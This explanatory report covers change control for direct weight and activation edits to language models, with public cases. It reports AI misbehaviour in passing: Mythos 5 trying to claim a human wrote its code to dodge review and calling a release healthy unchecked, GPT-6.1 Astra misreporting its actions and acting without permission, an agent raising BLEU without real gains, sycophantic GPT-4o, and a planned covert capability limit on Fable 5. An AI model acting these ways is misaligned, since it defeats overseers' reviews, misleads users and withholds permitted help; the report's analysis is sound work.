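# Change control and sign-off for direct edits to AI model weights and activations

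## What are weight edits and activation edits, and what is change control?

A weight edit is a small, targeted change to a language model's stored parameters, meant to alter one fact or behaviour. An activation edit changes the values the model computes while it runs and leaves the stored parameters alone. Either one lets a developer change how a model behaves without retraining it. Change control is an older practice from conventional software and hardware. It requires a proposed change to pass a set of steps before it reaches users, and it includes a record of who approved the change. No public standard yet sets out how those steps should apply to edits inside a language model.

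### Weights, layers and activations

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers it uses to predict the next token from the text so far. Large models have billions of weights, according to MIT News. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay fixed once a developer deploys the model.

The weights are arranged in layers, which process the text one after another. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.54 billion weights in 28 layers. Each layer consists of an attention block, which carries information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately. The MLPs contain three quarters of that model's weights.

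Activations are the values a model's layers compute as they process a particular text. Two users with different prompts share the same weights but get different activations, and these activations do not change the weights.

For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers (1,536 in the Qwen model), and each layer adds its output to that list instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream, and whatever it adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token. An edit at layer 10 of 28 therefore changes the input to the 18 layers that follow, which is why one small change can redirect a whole answer and why its effects are hard to confine.

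### Editing one weight matrix

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known weight edit, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where a model retrieves a fact, they ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then scrambled the subject's name so that the model lost the answer. In a third run they kept the scrambled name but restored one internal state at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 factual statements, scrambling lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. MLPs accounted for much more of this effect than attention did, so the team chose to edit an MLP in a middle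 layer.

ROME treats one weight matrix in that MLP, W, as a lookup table. A vector k that stands for the subject goes in (the key), and a vector that holds what the model has stored about the subject comes out (the value). To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor needs a matrix that returns a new value v for the key k and disturbs other lookups as little as possible. The solution is

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

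The key k is an average of the activations at the subject's last token when the subject follows each of 50 short, random pieces of text. An optimisation finds v, the MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris" while keeping its predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text, so it records which directions ordinary inputs occupy. Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia.

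Λ is a column vector and (C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a row vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that their product is a rank-one matrix, which ROME adds to the original weights. The method is named after this rank-one update. The edited weights map k to v, since W'k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. For any other input x, the output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀx, which is the fixed vector Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀx. That number is zero only when x is orthogonal to C⁻¹k.

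A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Let W and C both be the identity matrix I, so that every input comes out unchanged before the edit. Let the key be k = (1, 0) and the requested output be v = (1, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1), and the edited matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The input (1, 0) now gives (1, 1), as the editor wanted, and (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But (0.6, 0.8) now gives (0.6, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8), a change the editor didn't ask for. This input's overlap with the key is 0.6, so its output changes by 0.6 times Λ.

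C is meant to reduce this leak where it would matter most, and in practice it is not the identity matrix. Suppose a sample of ordinary text yields eleven keys: one (1, 0), one (0, 1) and nine copies of (0.6, 0.8). The formula then gives a different edit for the same request.

| Input | Output before | Output after, C = I | Output after, C from the eleven keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
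| (0.6, 0.8), common | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.89) |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.36) |

The leak onto the common input shrinks from 0.6 to 0.09, but the rare input, which the simpler edit did not affect, now moves by 0.64. Summed over the sample, the squared disturbance to the other keys falls from 3.24 to 0.48, so the second edit is much better by its own measure. But it has moved the remaining damage to inputs that ordinary text seldom contains, so a test that samples ordinary text would mostly miss it. The toy case shows where the leak comes from, but not how large it will be in real models, which have thousands of dimensions and more room to keep keys apart.

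Some of the leak is intended, because an edit that worked only for one exact wording of a question would be useless. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of editing methods and their side effects, defines the standard terms. Reliability is the share of edit requests on which the edited model gives the new answer. Generalisation is the same share on neighbouring inputs, which early studies created by rephrasing the question. Locality is the share of unrelated inputs on which the answer stays the same. Generalisation and locality conflict whenever a rephrased question and an unrelated one have similar keys.

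Meng and colleagues describe ROME modestly, as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. It changes one fact at a time, and each change works in only one direction. If an edit teaches a model where the Space Needle is, the model needs a second edit before it gives the matching answer to a question about the city's iconic landmark.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed how little an activation edit requires. They ran a model on the prompt "Love" and on the prompt "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer in each run, and subtracted the second from the first. The difference is a steering vector. While the model answers a user, the developer adds that vector to the stream at the same layer:

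h' = h + αv.

Here h is the activation, α sets the strength, and v is the steering vector (unrelated to the value v in ROME). The method requires no training and works with a single pair of prompts. Injecting a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2 XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one, and the vector picks up all of them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduces this noise by building each vector from hundreds of varied pairs. Later methods also contrast examples but use different statistics. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) attaches 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer to each of 100 ordinary instructions, which gives 10,000 contrasting pairs. Its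 vector is the direction along which the activations of those examples vary most. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a model answer in JSON, a structured data format, by comparing prompts with and without an instruction to use the format and averaging the differences.

The strength α needs tuning by hand. Too little has no effect, and too much makes the text incoherent.

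Plain steering acts on every input. A refusal vector strong enough to make a model turn down harmful requests also makes it turn down a question about which countries use the euro. Lee and colleagues therefore use a second vector, the condition vector, which they extract from examples of the kind of prompt that should trigger the change. As the model reads a prompt, the system computes how closely the activation lines up with the condition vector. It adds the behaviour vector from then on only if the similarity passes a threshold θ. This gives rules of the form "if the input is about hate speech, refuse". Besides the behaviour vector, a conditional edit includes the layers, the strength, the condition vector, the threshold and the direction of the comparison (above or below θ, depending on the layer). These all shape what users see, and changing any one of them makes a different edit.

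Weight edits and activation edits are more alike than their names suggest. ROME, a weight edit, changes a layer's output by a fixed vector multiplied by the input's overlap with a key. Activation addition, an activation edit, changes it by a fixed vector multiplied by a constant, and conditional steering switches that constant on and off. Koltcov and colleagues make the same connection for individual neurons. Each neuron in an MLP adds its own column of the output matrix to the residual stream, in proportion to how active it is, so editing that column installs a steering vector that only some inputs activate.

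Developers can convert one kind of edit into the other. *Steer2Edit* (2026) gives a formula that turns a steering signal into a permanent weight change. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses steering alone to change facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, which is usually done with weight edits. A company whose change control procedure covers only the weights file could therefore miss the same change in behaviour made by steering.

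### From one vector to full retraining

The table below places these edits among the other ways of changing a finished model, roughly from the smallest intervention to the largest.

| Intervention | What changes | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation edit | No stored weight; values during each run | As few as two prompts |
| Weight edit (rank-one or sparse) | One matrix, or a chosen set of weights | A key and a value for one fact, or a search for the right weights |
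| Weight steering | Weights across the model, along one direction | Two small training runs |
| Adapter | A small set of extra trained weights; the originals stay fixed | Training on examples |
| Unlearning | An adapter, some layers or the whole model | Training meant to remove knowledge or a skill |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Training on a new data set |
| Full retraining | Every weight, from the beginning | The original training, again |

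Fierro and Roger developed the version of weight steering in the third row. They train one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, subtract one set of weight changes from the other, and add or remove the resulting direction. The best-known adapter method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), also adds a product of thin matrices to the original weights. ROME's edit has the same form, with matrices as thin as possible, but its numbers come from a formula instead of a training run. Unlearning is hard to place in the table because the term describes an aim and gives little indication of how much of the model changes.

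An edit can be small in how many numbers it takes to specify, how many weights it changes, or how much it changes each one. A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL can be specified with 8,000 numbers, because the model's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions and each MLP has 6,400 neurons. But the edit can alter all 10.24 million entries of the matrix it is added to, about 0.7% of the model. A sparse edit may change far fewer weights, but change each of them more.

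Developers have three reasons to prefer the methods at the top of the table. Hsueh and colleagues describe retraining and fine-tuning as either expensive or harmful to a model's overall performance. Xiong and colleagues point to quick iteration and to providers' need to satisfy different customers from one underlying model. Most of Lee and colleagues' experiments take less than an hour to repeat. The third reason is precision, which, unlike the other two, needs checking each time. An edit appears to change one thing and leave the rest alone, which is how *The Anatomy of an Edit* states the aim of the field.

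### The steps of change control

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains much of the vocabulary that American organisations use for change control. Its glossary defines *configuration control* as a process for controlling modifications to hardware, firmware, software and documentation to protect a system against improper changes before, during and after its introduction. The list doesn't mention model weights or steering vectors, but "software" can easily be read to include them. The glossary also defines a *baseline configuration*, a documented set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and accepted. After that, an organisation may alter it only by going through change control.

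NIST's catalogue of security controls includes one for configuration changes, CM-3. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* covers the proposal, justification, implementation, testing and review of changes, and the final decision on them. It also mentions boards that approve proposed changes. Local versions add practical details. Under Tarleton State University's *CM-3*, for example, the people responsible for a system decide how to classify and prioritise requests, assess possible impacts and handle emergency changes.

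If a developer wants to release a vector that makes a language model answer in JSON, the sequence might run as follows.

1. Request. Someone writes down what should change, for whom and why, and names the baseline model, the approved version against which everyone will compare the result. This opens the change record.
2. Impact analysis. Engineers work out what else the vector could affect: other output formats, other languages, refusals of harmful requests.
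3. Test. They run the edited model, in the exact configuration that will serve users, on the intended task. They also repeat earlier tests to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Engineers call these regression tests.
4. Approval. A named person looks at the results and records a decision that the change may go out. This is the sign-off.
5. Release. The company usually starts with a small share of users and widens the group if nothing goes wrong, a practice known as staged rollout.
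6. Monitoring. Staff watch how the edited model behaves on real traffic, which always contains prompts that no test included.
7. Rollback. If monitoring turns up a problem, the company returns to the earlier approved version.

Applying this sequence to model edits is an adaptation from other fields. Its logic comes from the NIST definitions, which were not written for model edits such as a 1,600-number vector.

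### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect

Impact analysis is difficult to adapt to model edits. An organisation that classifies its changes puts minor ones through a shorter process. The number of weights an edit changes can be a badly misleading guide to whether it is minor, even though it is the obvious measure to use.

An MIT team, Takehi and colleagues, gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and asked it to improve the small model's mathematics. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. The small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced this to a single direction in the residual stream and removed that direction from 131,072 weights in two layers, 0.016% of the total. The score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The score on IFEval, which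 tests whether a model follows instructions about things like format, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, although the practice problems had all been mathematics.

Kundu gave the same task to Claude Opus 5.5, which reached 58.1% on MATH-500 by editing the output end of the model and leaving the internal direction in place. The two edits therefore had broadly similar results, though they changed different parts of the model. Part of Claude's edit rescaled the model's last normalisation step, which makes its choice of words more random. This rescaling alone produced nearly all of the gain on IFEval, so a single scaling change affected much more than mathematics. These side effects were helpful, but nothing in the arithmetic makes helpful ones more likely. Xiong and colleagues found that their JSON vector, which changes no weights, also made models easier to trick into harmful answers.

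Koltcov and colleagues ran into a different problem, in which edits raised a model's score without making its solutions more accurate. They let an AI agent change at most 0.0084% of the Qwen mathematics model's weights to raise its BLEU score, which measures how closely an answer matches the wording of a reference. On second-order differential equations, the score rose by 24–32%, but the share of correct solutions stayed the same. The edits had made the model write formulas in the answer key's notation, and a reviewer who saw only the score would have approved them in the mistaken belief that the model had improved at mathematics. On a second task, sorting short comments by emotion, the same agent's edits improved classification quality several-fold.

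The size of an edit still gives some indication of its risk. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares AI-written edits with LoRA and with a rank-one update. On a model with 7 billion weights, the six edits that the AI editors completed averaged 89.7% on the target tasks, against 73.0% for LoRA and 79.0% for the rank-one update. The edits were larger on the bigger model, and only the large ones did damage. This is a reason to review large edits more closely, but a weak reason to approve small ones without close review, because the tests covered a limited set of tasks and an edit can cause harm outside them, as it does for the rare input in the two-dimensional example.

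The editor's confidence is no substitute for a test either. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested AI models on 42 tasks of reading, repairing and writing weights. The best agents could read small networks and write working controllers for simple games and machines, but they could not yet patch language models reliably or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. The Qwen repair probably succeeded because one removable fault was holding the model back. None of the edits in Kundu's replication helped Gemma 3 270M, which seldom falls into such loops.

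## What has happened when AI companies edited or updated their models?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, its report on how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. A passage on page 13 caused an outcry, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic had written there that Fable 5 would give weaker answers to users who wanted help developing frontier language models, without telling them. It named steering vectors and adapters among the possible methods, which makes this the clearest public case of a large developer preparing to edit a model it was selling.

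Most of the other public cases involve retraining or prompt changes. They are still useful because an edit would go through much the same reviews that failed in those cases.

### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that they differ in their safeguards. Most of these safeguards are classifiers, separate systems that look for requests on dangerous topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice.

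Anthropic originally planned to handle frontier AI development differently. Fable 5 would still handle requests about pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or the design of machine learning chips, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness on them through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)", and these limits would not be visible to the user. Anthropic has since removed the wording from the card, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes it.

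Prompt modification changes the text a model reads, and PEFT adds an adapter. Anthropic introduced the list with "such as", so it is unclear which methods it used. In the revised card, it describes the first version only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". That description would fit a steering vector, an adapter switched on for single requests, or perhaps even a rewritten prompt, so outsiders can't tell whether the model's activations were ever edited for any Fable 5 user.

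Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could have been large. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, at least 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer (0.03 divided by 0.1). The true share was probably lower, since companies that build AI tend to be heavy users. A fault in such a change would also be hard to detect from an overall average. Even if every affected answer had been useless, the success rate across all traffic would have fallen by at most 0.03 percentage points.

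Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's reason for the restriction. The company worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a safeguard inside the product would also stop people willing to ignore the terms.

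Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard came out later in a post quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can find the boundary of a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

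Much of the criticism was about the secrecy. Ready (2026) develops a small travel app that uses a search-ranking model he trained himself. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, he wrote that if Claude gave him bad advice about that model, he couldn't know whether Claude was confused, his problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect. He also doubted that anyone could define frontier work in a way that would last, since he was now fine-tuning a kind of model that had been a frontier research project five years earlier. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and works on open models, called a model that gets less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier, as it had for the other topics.

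Others objected to the restriction itself or to what it suggested about Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who thought the episode greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposed that the lab with the top model should instead give up using it for frontier work, and that everyone else should have access.

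Neither Ready nor Lambert identifies a specific answer that the safeguard made worse, though its secrecy would have made one very hard to find. Ordinary training also makes models reluctant about some topics in ways that no company announces, so the lack of disclosure alone doesn't make this case unusual. But Anthropic intended these answers to be worse, and a customer debugging a training pipeline needs to know whether the fault is in the pipeline or in the model's advice. Ready's complaint seems right on that point, even if the safeguard affected few people.

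Anthropic backed down a day after the release. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests in its apps now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model receive a refusal with a reason and can opt in to an automatic fallback. In a passage quoted in The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so users would see more false positives while it improved its classifiers. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

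The new arrangement also makes change control simpler. It replaces a modified Fable 5, which could have had its own side effects, with a routing rule and a model that Anthropic had already tested and released.

Anthropic had tested the first version before launch. It reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what it calls apparent distress. Staff then tracked signs of distress in the model's behaviour and internal activity, and the launched version showed no increase over the unmodified model. They also interviewed Claude models about the plan. Through testing, Anthropic caught a technical fault in a change made while the model ran. The launch still failed because customers would not accept a tool that might secretly hold back, and no benchmark covers that question.

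The card's short public changelog dates the revision to 11 June and lists the sections that changed. It doesn't reproduce the old text, which is still available because critics quoted it.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model again describes one set of weights released with two levels of safeguards. The introduction gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of what the added safeguards cover but doesn't mention frontier AI development. Since these are only examples, the omission is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the restriction.

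### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI had retrained the model, and the update went through more checks than a small edit probably would. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the checks failed.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of good advice. The updated GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a possible safety problem, partly because many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

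The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated the result. The training included reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers using several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

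Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the original training favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.4 points. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.6, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. Three separate tests that check only which answer is ahead would miss this. The same could happen with three steering vectors that different teams had approved separately.

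The combined model then went through several checks.

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | They weren't broad or deep enough, and no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy wasn't on their list, and managers gave more weight to the numbers |
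| Safety evaluations | Did not block the release | The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the model | Users seemed to like it | The measurements didn't capture sycophancy in enough detail |

OpenAI's description implies a further weakness in the A/B test, though the company doesn't state it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was both one of the new training rewards and one of the test's measurements. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval, whether or not its advice has improved. Similarly, the maths edits by Koltcov and colleagues raised the target score without producing more correct solutions.

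OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust the good measurements or the uneasiness of some expert testers, who had noticed something that none of the measurements covered. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched early use for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, which quickly reduced much of the harm. A full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, so the episode lasted about five days in total. The staged release did little to limit the number of people affected, because the rollout was complete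 before staff had identified the problem.

The company promised several reforms:

- It would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other offline tests and A/B experiments.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision, and some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
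- It would do more to check models against its Model Spec, the public document on how they should behave.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI didn't announce the April update prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Reviewers can misjudge a change by its size as easily when a model is retrained as when it is edited directly.

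### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Astra was a new model version, not a targeted edit, and this time the problem was found before the public had access to the model.

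The model had become less lazy but worse in other ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and stopping it from giving up when the task gets difficult.

The training that produced the improvement may well have caused the two regressions too. Teaching a model to persist can also teach it to keep going when it should stop and ask. An edit meant to reduce laziness could have the same side effect, and it would still pass a test that measured only laziness.

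The decision suggests that OpenAI kept at least one of its promises. At the time of the GPT-4o update, it used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they seldom blocked a launch directly. In 2026, a regression in deception helped stop a launch. A single case can't show that OpenAI applies the rule consistently. The company also had a commercial reason to stop the launch, because customers let these models act on their computers and a model that misreports its actions is a poor product. Pearl's account includes no scores, so outsiders don't know how large a regression was enough to affect the decision.

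### The Grok prompt change that bypassed review

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said publicly that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change, which altered neither weights nor activations, violated the company's policies by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

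xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it. OpenAI's reviewers had seen the GPT-4o update and misjudged it, whereas xAI's reviewers had no chance to judge the Grok change at all. Better tests would have helped OpenAI, but they would have done nothing for xAI, which needed a system that refuses to deploy a change without a recorded approval. The company promised extra checks so that employees couldn't alter the prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

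Steering vectors could have the same gap. If the serving system loads its vectors from a settings file, anyone who can write to that file can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

AI agents can also try to avoid review. Anthropic's list of ways Mythos 5 fell short of human researchers includes a case in which the model tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. In another case, the model reported that a production release was healthy without checking enough. Companies that let agents prepare or deploy edits will need approvals that an agent can't give itself.

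### Steering as a demonstration and as a test

Anthropic had already let the public use a steered model two years before Fable 5. Its researchers had found a pattern of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024 they strengthened that pattern and released the model as "Golden Gate Claude" for about a day. It brought up the bridge in conversations on almost any subject, and sometimes claimed to be the bridge when users asked about its physical form.

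This was an activation edit, and the demonstration was meant to show its side effects. Users knowingly chose the altered model and could switch back to the normal one. Steering doesn't require secrecy, so the secrecy that upset Fable 5's critics was a product choice.

Anthropic also steers models while it tests them. A model may behave better when it picks up signs of being tested than it would with real users, so the evaluators suppress the internal signals associated with test awareness and see what changes. In Mythos 5, Anthropic suppressed awareness of being evaluated and, separately, awareness of being graded. Steering against awareness of being graded also changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. A side effect like that makes one test result harder to interpret, but in a deployed model it would reach every user whose requests triggered the edit.

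Companies also use prompts to patch faults in a trained model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic addressed most of these problems by updating the system prompt on its website, claude.ai, while it worked on a training fix for later models. That prompt doesn't protect people who use the same weights through another company's app, unless that company writes similar instructions. Test results can therefore differ between claude.ai and the model without that prompt, so a reviewer needs to know which one a score describes.

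### How common are deployed edits?

The public cases give only a rough idea of how often companies edit the models they serve.

| Case | Kind of change | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude, 2024 | Activation edit | Users who chose it, for about a day |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Retraining, then an emergency prompt change | ChatGPT users |
| Grok on X, 2025 | Prompt change | Users of X |
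| Fable 5, first safeguard, 2026 | Prompt change, activation edit or adapter | An estimated 0.03% of traffic |
| Fable 5, revised safeguard, 2026 | Routing to another model | Users with flagged requests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | New model version | Nobody, since OpenAI cancelled the release |

Of the six cases, only Golden Gate Claude was certainly an edit to a model's internals, and it was a demonstration. None was certainly a weight edit of the kind ROME makes.

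This fits a common view that large labs mostly retrain their models. OpenAI's five major GPT-4o updates support that view, since each involved new post-training. In online discussions of AI safety, some people go further and doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic uses steering vectors in deployed models at all. The first Fable 5 safeguard makes that doubt harder to maintain, because Anthropic named steering as an available method for a commercial product, although it may have used a different one.

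Companies that sell editing tools provide less evidence about edited models in public use than one might expect. Goodfire, a start-up that studies how models work internally, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its post *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform for understanding, reshaping and monitoring models, and names Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic among the company's partners. But Goodfire's main result for language models, a halving of hallucinations, came from retraining with reinforcement learning, guided by what its researchers had found inside the model. The post gives no figure for how many customers serve a directly edited model to the public.

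The small number of known cases is weak evidence that edits are rare, because a case usually becomes public only when users notice a change or the company chooses to describe it. Users do notice broad changes. Goldman recalls that earlier in 2026 developers complained that Anthropic had quietly altered its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse. A change that affected three requests in 10,000 would have been much harder for them to spot, and the public learned of it because Anthropic described it.

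## Does an edit make the intended change and nothing else?

Edited models nearly always give the new answer when a test repeats the wording of the edit. They give it much less often when writing freely, and their answers about other facts that depend on the new one usually don't change. Side effects vary with the method and the model, and grow with the number of edits already made. A few edits by a good method seldom change general benchmark scores, but these benchmarks are poor at detecting the damage that so few edits can do.

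### How researchers score an edit

Most studies of weight edits score reliability (often under the name *efficacy*), generalisation to reworded prompts, and locality (also called *specificity*).

Papers use different tests for whether an edit has produced the new answer. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) requires the new answer to be the most probable of all. Suppose an edit is meant to change the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, and the edited model gives Paris a probability of 3%, Seattle 2% and London 40%. The edit passes the first test but fails the second. A ruined model that no longer favors either answer would also score about 50% on the first test, so a score near 50% on that test means failure.

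### Why standard tests overstate success

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. For each question that Llama-2-7b-chat got wrong, they started from the original weights and edited in the right answer. Across six editing methods, the edited models answered an average of 38.5% of these questions correctly, compared with about 96% reported in earlier work.

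The new questions were only slightly harder than the old ones. When the team applied its own scoring to ZsRE, a standard editing benchmark, average efficacy there fell from 95.6% to 43.8%. Most of the gap came from four habits of the older tests:

- They pose the bare question, without the task instructions that a real prompt would contain.
- They use teacher forcing, which replaces each token the model writes with the correct one before it writes the next. A model that gets the first word of a name wrong still receives the right first word, and can then earn credit for the second.
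- They give partial credit for matching some of the answer's tokens.
- They cut the output off at the length of the right answer, so nothing the model writes afterwards counts.

Yang and colleagues removed these habits in controlled comparisons on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 questions. Their results, put in sequence, show how much each habit contributes. MEMIT, in the third column, extends ROME to many facts at once by spreading the change over several layers. WISE keeps new facts in a side memory.

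| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| With task instructions | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| And the model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| And a judge model marks the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| And the model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The last step causes the largest drop because edited models often give a right answer and then keep writing until they add something wrong. One correctly wrote "April 1st", then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Llama-3-8b has had no chat training and may ramble even without an edit, so editing may not account for all of that drop. But ROME did only slightly better on Llama-2-7b-chat, at 58.5%.

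A high locality score can also mislead, because an edit that rarely takes effect can't disturb much else. GRACE, a method that stores edits in an external lookup table, scored 100% for locality after 1,000 edits in a row, but about 2% for efficacy under realistic conditions.

### Negated questions and related facts

An edited model can also give the new answer where it is wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of nine methods. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then gave the model the opening "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where "English" is now the only wrong answer. On their version of CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false edits, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer for 95.6% of plain prompts and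 73.1% of negated ones. When the edits instead took the form "is not English", the model still completed the plain sentence with "English" 83.0% of the time.

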